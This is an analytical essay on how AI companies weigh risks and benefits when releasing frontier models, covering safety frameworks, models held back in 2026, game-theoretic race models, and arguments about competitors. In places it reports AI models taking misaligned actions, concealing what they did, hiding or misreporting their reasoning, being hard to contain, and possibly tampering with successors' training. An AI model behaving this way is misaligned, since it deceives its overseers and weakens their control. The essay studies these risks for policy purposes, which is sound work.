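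This shows that a company can be wrong about its own safeguards for almost a year, though not that the true risks are high. A risk determination that depends on those safeguards therefore needs a margin for faults nobody has found. In August, Anthropic added a small margin of this kind. It thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" for misalignment risk, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. According to the review by Mythos 5, senior people at the company had argued on both sides.

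### How OpenAI and Meta decide

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the test is instead whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model at the "high" capability level needs such safeguards before release, and one at the "critical" level also needs them during development. The test does not include benefits, so it resembles a limit on risk, although the framework does not express that limit as a number.

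The advantage is that OpenAI can't justify a dangerous release by imagining enormous benefits. But the people who apply the word "sufficiently" still have to do much of the weighing. Whether GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate for forbidden hacking requests is sufficient depends on how much harm the remaining 8.5% could cause, and on what people would lose if OpenAI waited for a better figure. If a model had no benefits, there would be no reason to accept even a 1% failure rate. OpenAI is therefore making a judgement about benefits, even if it doesn't write it down.

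Meta's 2025 framework combines the two approaches. If risk reaches a critical level, Meta stops development, however useful the model might be. Below that level, Meta explicitly weighs the benefits against the remaining risk. British safety regulators use a similar combination, but Meta's framework has the same weakness as Anthropic's approach if nobody measures the benefits.

The rules can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a model would save thousands of lives a year through medical research, but its safeguards leave a small but real risk of a severe attack. Anthropic could release it if it judged that the lives saved were worth the risk. Meta could release it only if the model was below the critical level. OpenAI would have to consider the risk sufficiently low without counting the lives saved. If a model only made office work a little faster, OpenAI could release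 it while Anthropic might not, because a risk that OpenAI considers sufficiently low might still be too large for so little benefit.

### The models that companies held back

In 2026 the companies' choices varied more than their written rules. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Its programme for these partners, Project Glasswing, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. On 2 June Anthropic (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries would join.

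Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its previous models. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases, earlier versions of it had tried to conceal what they did.

The restriction did not keep everyone out. In April, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to gain access to several models. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights. Still, an analysis of restricted access should include the chance that unauthorized people gain access.

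By 10 June Anthropic had also announced Fable 5. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to invited users and Fable 5, with broader filters, to everyone else. This gives most customers the model's ordinary benefits while limiting its most dangerous uses to people the company has vetted.

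Defenders had about two months with a model of this class before the public got one. On Commey's illustrative figures, a two-month head start is long enough to protect a typical defender about 32% of the time. The filters on Fable 5 should extend the head start, since attackers can't freely use the abilities that defenders have, but how much depends on how well the filters work.

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Because of that request, outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI would have made the same choice under its own rule. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

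OpenAI's stated reason for slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra came from its framework. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in the model. OpenAI released it in September with stronger safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra despite rating it critical, so it evidently did not treat that level as a reason to withhold a model indefinitely.

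Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. It told Axios that the model was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. Anthropic didn't cite danger in that explanation, though thezvi suggests that concern about harm, or about speeding up rivals, could also have played a part. Employees were using the model "heavily" for programming, for work by AI agents and to generate data.

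### When staff think a model is too dangerous to release

By November the doubts had spread to the companies' own staff. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at both companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Internal tests had shown that the models were hard or even impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some staff thought researchers could solve these problems. Others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, or to stop training new ones.

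The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Alarmed people also have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the account is specific and concerns models that outsiders can't examine, so dismissing it would be unwise.

Some staff feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of the models. Anthropic had delayed the main training of one recent model to allow more work on security.

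Anthropic is right about this, which is a reason not to treat internal use as the cautious choice. Keeping a model internal removes most of the danger from customers, such as a terrorist asking for help with a virus. But the danger from the model itself may be greatest during internal use, because the model could tamper with the training of its successors. thezvi also notes that Anthropic's protections against theft were not meant to stop nation states, which would be among those most likely to steal a model like Model 2. Anthropic reviews such models before using them internally, and it tried Model 2 in better-controlled settings first. However, that review is much shorter than the one before a public release, and it has to rely on tests of earlier versions.

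Six days after Mills's article, Anthropic went further. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Amodei announced the pause in an essay.

Three and a half months earlier, Anthropic had rated all four risks low and concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test. The two decisions are consistent, because models were improving quickly and a pause concerns future releases. But nobody could have predicted the pause from the August determination. In its policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but it doesn't name a level of risk at which it would do so.

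### Compared with a full analysis

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning than a simple threshold policy would require, so it is the fairest company to test against the nine steps of a full analysis.

| Step | What Anthropic's policy requires or its reports provide |
|---|---|
| Options and baseline | Risks against two baselines, but no required comparison of ways to release |
| Routes to severe harm | Four threats in detail |
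| Size of those risks | Test results, a few rough probabilities and ratings in words |
| Ordinary harms | Left to other policies and research |
| Benefits | Examples and some user numbers, but no values |
| Who gains and who bears the risk | Not required |
| Delay and reversibility | Not required |
| Uncertainty | Acknowledged, mostly in words |
| Decision rule | Benefits must justify risks, by no stated margin |

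The most surprising omission from the four threats in Anthropic's Risk Reports is hacking by the model's users. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it could do to computer systems, so the published determination doesn't weigh the danger behind the company's most important restriction of the year. thezvi understands the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but finds it odd to leave them out.

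Precise numbers could overstate how much a company knows. This is a serious concern for novel weapons, since Anthropic's own range spans a factor of 400, but less of a concern for benefits. Anthropic can count how many of the flaws found through Project Glasswing its partners had fixed by the time Fable 5 came out. It can also survey the 10,000 scientists about how much time they saved, and check how many legitimate biology questions its filters block.

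Anthropic has already tried several of the options, which would also make them easier to compare. It has given the same model weights to invited users as Mythos 5 and to the public as Fable 5, and has kept Model 2 for its own staff. For each arrangement, it could estimate the benefit, the remaining risk and the effect of waiting another three months. These estimates would be rough, but unlike a finding that the company's work as a whole does more good than harm, they would show whether general release was better than restricted access.

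## How does competition change which releases a company finds worthwhile?

Even a company that estimated every benefit and risk correctly could release models that do more harm than good, because outsiders bear most of the harm and the company can lose its customers if it delays.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies have finished equally good models, and each can release now or after three more months of safety work. If one releases first, it earns 10 units and the other earns nothing. If they release together, each earns 5. Each release adds a chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 1,000 units. That chance is 1% if the company releases now and 0.1% if it does the safety work first. If a disaster happens, each company bears 20 units of the loss, whoever caused it, and outsiders bear the rest. Society gains 6 units if at least one company releases now, because customers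 get the new tools three months sooner.

All these numbers are invented. Society's total excludes the companies' earnings and the benefits after the three months, because customers pay the same 10 units in every case and the later benefits are also the same.

| Company A | Company B | A's payoff | B's payoff | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases now | Releases now | 4.6 | 4.6 | −14 |
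| Releases now | Waits | 9.78 | −0.22 | −5 |
| Waits | Releases now | −0.22 | 9.78 | −5 |
| Waits | Waits | 4.96 | 4.96 | −2 |

If both companies release now, the chance of a disaster is 2%. Each company earns 5 and has an expected loss of 0.4, while society gains 6 and has an expected loss of 20.

If B waits, A gets 9.78 by releasing now and 4.96 by waiting. If B releases now, A gets 4.6 by releasing now and −0.22 by waiting. Releasing now is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both release now. Each would do better if both waited, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. But each company loses only 0.36 units from the race, so the companies have little reason of their own to agree to wait, even though society loses 12 units.

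How much of the loss would a company have to bear before it preferred to wait? Call that amount L. If the rival waits, waiting is better when

5 − 0.002L > 10 − 0.011L

and if the rival releases now, waiting is better when

−0.011L > 5 − 0.02L

Both conditions reduce to 0.009L > 5, so L must exceed about 556 of the 1,000 units. In general, a company waits only if the extra risk from rushing, multiplied by the company's own loss, is greater than what it gains by being first.

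Competing companies may release a model even when both expect to lose by it. If L, the amount each company would lose in a disaster, is 400 units, both still release now, and each has an expected payoff of −3. A company that waited while its rival released would do worse, at −4.4, because it would lose all the customers to the rival and still be exposed to a disaster from the rival's release. Both companies release at an expected loss whenever L is between 250 and 556.

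If both chances of disaster are 100 times smaller, releasing now adds 0.01% and waiting adds 0.001%. The companies still rush, but society gets 5.8 (6 − 0.2), compared with −0.02 if both wait. When severe harm is almost impossible, the race does no damage and gets useful products to customers sooner, as competition does in most markets. If waiting always removes nine-tenths of the risk, racing leaves society worse off than waiting once each early release carries a risk of more than about 0.33%. The companies' own payoffs hardly change at that point, so they have no commercial reason to notice passing it.

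### Trading safety for speed

Real companies aren't equally capable, and they can choose how much safety work to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several such teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. When e is 1, another team's success is therefore as bad for a team as a disaster.

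Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n if there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

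Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
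| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is usually more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety according to its lead over the runner-up, and if the two are nearly level, it takes almost no precautions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little relative to risk-taking (low μ) and teams don't much mind a rival winning (low e). If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

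The model probably overstates the temptation to cut corners on safety, because in it the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. It also leaves out the losing teams' safety, although in the AI industry the companies that come second and third release their AI systems too.

### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change both assumptions. They model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. As before, each side's performance k is its capability minus its safety, but a lead now only makes victory more likely:

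P(A wins) = e^(m × k_A) / (e^(m × k_A) + e^(m × k_B))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number m measures how decisive the race is. Suppose A leads by 0.1 in performance, a tenth of what a state could gain by dropping all precautions. A then wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety increases the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer. In the main example in Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6. Public knowledge can reduce the danger by showing that one side is far ahead, or increase it by showing that the two are close. When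 luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain too little from cutting corners to justify the danger.

The Cold War provides an example of each effect. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly to catch up. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have slowed that race. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, publicly showed that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States then sped up its own satellite programme.

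When the loser's safety also affects the risk of disaster, each side's care provides only part of everyone's protection, so each is tempted to take less care and rely on the other. Less capable sides also have a reason to take more care, because their choices now matter even if they lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the temptation to take less care is stronger, so the expected risk of disaster rises. This version fits AI companies better, because the losing companies' models are also in use.

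In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI companies regularly published results about their models' capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. Nobody has measured m for the AI industry, so their result doesn't settle whether publishing more about unreleased models would help.

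The most dangerous competitor may be one that is slightly behind rather than level. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or one is very far behind, the weaker side doesn't use the technology until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the weaker side is close behind, it uses the technology early despite the danger, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up. A company in third place with a good model might therefore have more reason to rush than either leader.

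### More companies

In the two-company game, a company that rushes while the other waits earns 10 instead of 5. With four companies, each earns 2.5 if all wait, so a company that rushes alone gains 7.5. Waiting is then worthwhile for a company only if it would bear more than 833 of the 1,000 units, up from 556 with two companies. If all four rush and each adds its own 1% risk, society's total falls to −34.

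Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a model where companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Safety lowers the chance of doom. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, each company puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

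They also find that a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value but companies keep racing, as in the two-company game when each company bears 400 units. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that this happens because a disaster would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. That would explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions on it, though an insincere executive would behave the same way.

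More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of companies. With few competitors, extra resources can make the race safer because companies spend some of them on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make the race less safe when there are few companies. The model's results favour having few companies, but the model doesn't include the danger of so few companies controlling a powerful technology.

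A company can also influence its rivals by committing to go slower. In the Chicago model, if one company does this credibly, the others slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. That doesn't happen in the two-company game, where rushing gains a company the same 5 units whatever its rival does. The results differ because the Chicago model lets companies adjust their speed by degrees, and a company needs less speed to compete with a slower rival. The commitment has to be hard to reverse, so a policy that the company can rewrite at any time isn't enough.

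### When to release

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models the choice of release date. Two companies develop models that become better and safer over time, but at a diminishing rate. The first to release gets a share α > ½ of the market, and the other gets the rest. Each company would like to wait for a better model but fears that the other will release just before it does. Economists call this a preemption game.

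In Qi's example, a model's quality after t years of development is 1 − e^(−γt), and the harm it causes is proportional to the square of how far its quality falls short of 1. If γ is 1 and companies discount future profits by 10% a year, a company without a rival would release after about 29 months. With a rival, the first release comes after 12.6 months if the first company to release gets 55% of the market, after 8.6 months if it gets 60%, and after 4.6 months if it gets 70%. Even a small advantage from being first cuts development time by more than half. The model released after 8.6 months would do about 29 times as much harm as the one released after 29 months.

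Even the company without a rival releases earlier than is best for society, because it doesn't count the harm to outsiders. Competition therefore explains only part of why releases come too early.

In Qi's example, both companies release on the early date, but this doesn't follow from the payoffs. If the first company gets a 60% share, the second would do better to finish its work and release in month 29 than to release in month 8.6 and share the market, so the example supports only one rushed release.

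The assumption that more development makes a model safer is a more serious limitation. It fits an ordinary product with faults that engineers can fix, but a frontier model trained for another year may have fewer faults and also be better at hacking. Qi's result applies to time spent on testing and safeguards, but it may not hold for time spent making the model more capable.

### Why a race might take 18 months instead of 69

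In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster companies develop AI when they race, and why. The paper covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Gan models three companies that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the future profits of all three.

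When the companies race, each spends 50% of its computing power on this research, and the period lasts 18 months. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, each spends 0.06%, and the period lasts 69 months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

Most of the figures for the race are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the 50%. The model calculates the 69 months and the 6% from these assumptions. The common rule isn't necessarily best for society, because it leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what people outside the companies lose in a catastrophe.

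Two forces make the racing companies go faster than the common rule would allow. One is the contest for customers, because a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win the market. The other is that each company counts only its own third of the danger it creates. Gan measures them by asking how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period, before a company would accept it:

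required reduction = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

In these terms, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), N is the number of companies, κ (kappa) is the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. For three companies, the terms are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5%, which add up to about 8.3%. A racing company therefore waits another month only if doing so reduces the hazard by about 8.3%, whereas the industry as a whole would wait for a 0.25% reduction.

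The contest's share of the difference in catastrophe risk depends on whether one removes it before or after making the companies count all the danger they create. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction under the common rule. If the companies first have to count all the danger, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every private gain from speed were three times as large.

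| Chance of catastrophe in the race | Contest's share if removed first | Contest's share if removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

With a 25% risk, the contest explains less than half of the difference on average. Below a risk of about 12%, no value of κ makes the companies choose to spend 50% on research. Gan also chose κ to produce that 50%, so the model shows how strong the contest would have to be, not how strong it is. The calculation does support the claim that neither force alone produces a race this fast. The companies would spend 0.33% of their computing power on research without the contest, and 3.1% if they counted all their own danger.

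The risk also rises with the number of companies. Two companies would take almost 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance. If one of three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would reduce their research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one the common rule achieves. This agrees with the Chicago result that restraint can spread, but the effect is modest. If the company slowed down less and the prize were small enough, its rivals might speed up instead.

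More safety work also reduces risk less than one might expect. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing companies would raise their spending on capabilities from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes the same effect, called risk compensation, in which people take more risks when a technology becomes safer, sometimes enough to cancel the improvement.

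Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their discoveries about capabilities immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each company's research would affect everyone's arrival date and danger equally. But the catastrophe in this model is a loss of control over AI. The model leaves out the help that publishing these discoveries would give to terrorists and foreign rivals.

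### When shared danger is enough

A large enough danger can restrain even a selfish company, because the company would suffer too. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works this out for a race to superintelligence between two sides. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it alone, there is a probability p of doom, which costs both sides D. Otherwise the builder gains W. Building alone is worse than a joint pause when

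p > W / (W + D)

If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold, each side prefers to pause if it is sure the other will, but still prefers to build if it expects the other to build. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The problem is then one of trust, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because neither side wants to build while the other pauses.

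The post is right that a race isn't always a prisoner's dilemma, but the argument depends on a disaster that would also harm the decision-makers. It applies when executives fear that AI will kill everyone, but much less when a release might help someone attack a hospital in another country.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study companies that can change speed at any time and care only about profit. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own models improve and shrinks at rate β as its rival's do. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the companies' top speed. While the best model is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

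Suppose that α is 20% a year, β is 12% and g is one half, and that the yearly risk is constant whenever the best model is ahead. The companies' profits grow by 8% a year if both race and by 4% if both keep pace with safety research. When the risk is below 4%, the difference between these growth rates, lasting restraint is impossible because either company would do better by racing. When the risk is above 10%, racing without restraint is unstable because a leading company gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. Between 4% and 10%, the companies may race or restrain themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. The lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper limit is (1 − g)α.

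These are large risks for a company to believe it faces. By comparison, Anthropic's "low" rating for novel weapons covers yearly probabilities up to about 0.2%, and a disaster involving such weapons wouldn't necessarily destroy the company. A company that believed its own risk report would have little selfish reason to slow down because of that threat. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also bore some of society's losses. Faster safety research also helps, because companies then gain less by running ahead of it.

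Restraint also depends on how soon each company can see what the other is doing. In an extension of the model, new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before the company deploys them, so a company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 15% a year, restraint lasts at a yearly risk of 4.5% only if the delay is shorter than about nine months. At a risk of 6%, the delay can be as long as 3.4 years.

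This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes races more dangerous, but the two models make different assumptions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so knowledge can only reveal how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh let companies respond to each other, so knowledge also discourages cheating. Repeated responses are the more realistic assumption for AI companies, because they release new models every few months and watch each other closely. That assumption would fit less well if a single breakthrough could end the race before anyone had time to respond.

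### When liability or reputation is enough

Liability can make a company bear losses that would otherwise fall on other people. In the two-company game, splitting the 1,000-unit loss equally isn't enough, because each company would bear 500 and would have to bear more than 556 to choose to wait. If each company were instead liable for the whole of any disaster its own release caused, it would bear all 1,000, and both would wait without any agreement.

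In practice the company might pay much less. If courts could trace only half of such disasters to the company responsible, the expected bill would be 500, and both companies would rush again. A company worth 300 units can't pay more than that before it goes bankrupt. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, unless the law also requires insurance or some other guarantee of payment.

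Even full liability can fail to stop companies from rushing a release. Suppose releasing now carries a 0.5% risk instead of 1%. Rushing then adds 4 units of expected damage, but a company still gains 5 by being first, so both release now. Society gets −4, compared with −2 if both wait. The 5 units come from the rival and are not a gain to society, so charging companies for the harm they cause doesn't remove the incentive to take them. Qi finds that a tax equal to the harm likewise corrects part of the problem but leaves the race to be first.

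Concern for reputation does most to discourage faults that happen often and that customers can see. If releasing now raised the chance of an embarrassing failure by 50 percentage points, and such a failure cost a company 10 units of sales, the expected loss would be 5 units. That is slightly more than the 4.82 units a company gains by rushing in the original game, so it would wait. Companies therefore have a good reason to fix a model that often gives customers wrong answers.

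It is a much weaker reason to prevent a rare catastrophe. Rushing raises that chance by only 0.9 percentage points, so the damage to the company would have to exceed 556 units, more than 50 times the whole prize, to deter it. Customers also can't reward the more careful company, because they rarely see any difference. A release avoids disaster 99% of the time at a 1% risk and 99.9% of the time at a 0.1% risk.

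## Does it justify a release that a competitor would release anyway?

In the two-company game, each company rushes because it expects its rival to rush, and it could also offer that expectation as a justification. Suppose a rival will soon release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Attackers could then use the rival's model, so a more careful company would protect almost nobody by holding its own model back. Its customers would wait longer for a useful product, and it would lose revenue that could have paid for safety research. On this view, the company should count only the risk that its own release adds.

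The argument that a competitor would release anyway is serious because a decision should normally depend on the difference it makes. A library protects nobody by locking up a chemistry textbook that every bookshop sells, but a frontier model may not be much like that textbook.

### How much risk a release adds

A simple formula shows what the argument depends on:

added risk = r × (1 − q × s)

Here r is the risk that the release would pose if no comparable model existed, q is the chance that a comparable model is available anyway, and s is the share of r that such a model would already create. Suppose r is 2% and q and s are both 0.9. The added risk is then 2% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 0.38%, which is less than a fifth of r. These numbers are invented, like the others in this section's calculations.

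The value of s depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives three conditions for a rival's model to make the company's safeguards pointless. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The brief rates the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely. A terrorist might choose a famous model over a more dangerous but little-known one, or might be unable to run an open-weight model.

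Accidents are different, because a rival's equally bad chatbot doesn't protect someone who gets dangerous medical advice from yours, and a second faulty product usually exposes more people. Likewise, two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control are roughly twice as dangerous as one. Williams and colleagues point out that escaped models might also exchange code or strategies. In that case s is negative, because each model makes the other more dangerous.

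With r at 2% and q at 0.9, the formula gives these results:

| Kind of harm | s | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, where almost every attacker could use the rival's model instead | 0.9 | 0.38% |
| Misuse, where half the danger comes from attackers who couldn't or wouldn't switch | 0.5 | 1.1% |
| Accidents with the company's own system | 0 | 2% |
| Harms that get worse when both models are available | −0.2 | 2.36% |

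A company can't discount all of these risks by the same amount. Evidence that terrorists could get the same help elsewhere doesn't show whether the company's own agents will break into someone's network.

### Why "anyway" is hard to establish

The probability q has to be the chance that the rival releases its model if the company holds back. This may be very different from the chance that it releases under current conditions, because the rival may be rushing in response to the company. Suppose the rival's model carries the same 2% risk of misuse as the company's, and the rival will release it with 90% probability if the company releases but only 50% if the company waits. If the company waits, the expected risk is half of 2%, or 1%. If it releases, the risk is its own 2% plus a 90% chance of the further 0.2% that the rival's model would add, or 2.18%. The release therefore adds 1.18%, about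 three times the 0.38% that the company would calculate if it assumed q was 0.9 whether or not it released.

For accidents, where s is 0, the same release adds 2.8%, which is more than its own 2% because it also makes a second dangerous release more likely.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The weak point is the word "unavoidably", because a rival's model is unavoidable once its weights are on the internet, but not while the rival is still deciding whether to release it, and least of all if the rival is watching to see what Anthropic does.

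The justification also depends on timing. It is much weaker if the rival will release its model eventually than if it will do so within days. Suppose the 2% risk builds up evenly over a year and the rival's model is certain to arrive after six months. The company's release adds the full 1% in the first half of the year, before the rival's model arrives, and 0.1% in the second, for a total of 1.1%.

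Two companies can also make this argument about each other. If each is certain that the other will release, each calculates that its own model adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk. But the two models together create a risk of 2.2%, which would be zero if neither company released. Together, the companies count only 0.4 points of that risk and leave out the other 1.8.

Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could truthfully argue that its own precautions wouldn't have saved the worker. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable.

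Small additions to the risk also accumulate. If ten releases each add an independent 0.38% chance of disaster, the chance that at least one of them leads to disaster is about 3.7%, nearly twice the 2% risk that the first company was trying to excuse.

### The benefits need the same discount

If a rival's model would create most of the harm anyway, it would probably provide most of the benefit too. Suppose a release brings 10 units of benefit and a 2% chance of a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 20 units, so on its own the release is worth 10 − 20 = −10. A company that discounts only the risk counts 3.8 units of expected harm instead of 20, and concludes that the release is worth 6.2.

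But if the rival's model would also supply 90% of the benefit, the company's release adds only 1.9 units of benefit against 3.8 of harm, so it is still a bad release. In this example, the argument works only if the rival's model would create 90% of the harm but supply less than about 69% of the benefit. A company that justifies a release by pointing to its competitors therefore has to name a benefit that they don't offer. For Anthropic, that benefit is mostly its safety work, which is why the marginal-risk argument so often comes with a second argument about staying at the frontier.

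### Clauses about competitors

Several companies have written the argument into their safety policies, mainly as a reason to relax safeguards. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published such policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen used competitors' models as a baseline, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

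OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one of the clearest of these clauses. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
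4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. Its conditions require more than matching the worst competitor, which is how critics summarized them, but the fourth is easy to meet. If a rival's filter blocked half of all dangerous requests, a filter that blocked 51% would be more protective. How much the clause restrains OpenAI therefore depends almost entirely on the second condition, and OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase.

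Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The four conditions don't apply to that step. OpenAI was still using this framework when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported significantly stronger protections for that release.

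Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies offered equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because an attacker could use the other instead. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the definition.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that statement in September, but it may still accept weaker security for a model that is no more capable than publicly available ones. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with existing tools. Microsoft explicitly includes other developers' open-weight models, and Amazon's wording could include them too.

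### What a company would have to verify

Before relaxing its safeguards under such a clause, a company would have to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Williams and colleagues think each of these three points is very difficult to establish. Anthropic couldn't determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. A rival may exaggerate in its announcements what its model can do. It may also keep some safeguards secret, or use a different method that works equally well. Companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's. If a company were 80% sure of each point, and the points were independent, it could be only 51% sure that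 all three held.

A company that misjudges its rival would usually overestimate the rival's model or underestimate the rival's safeguards, and so weaken protections that were still preventing some harm.

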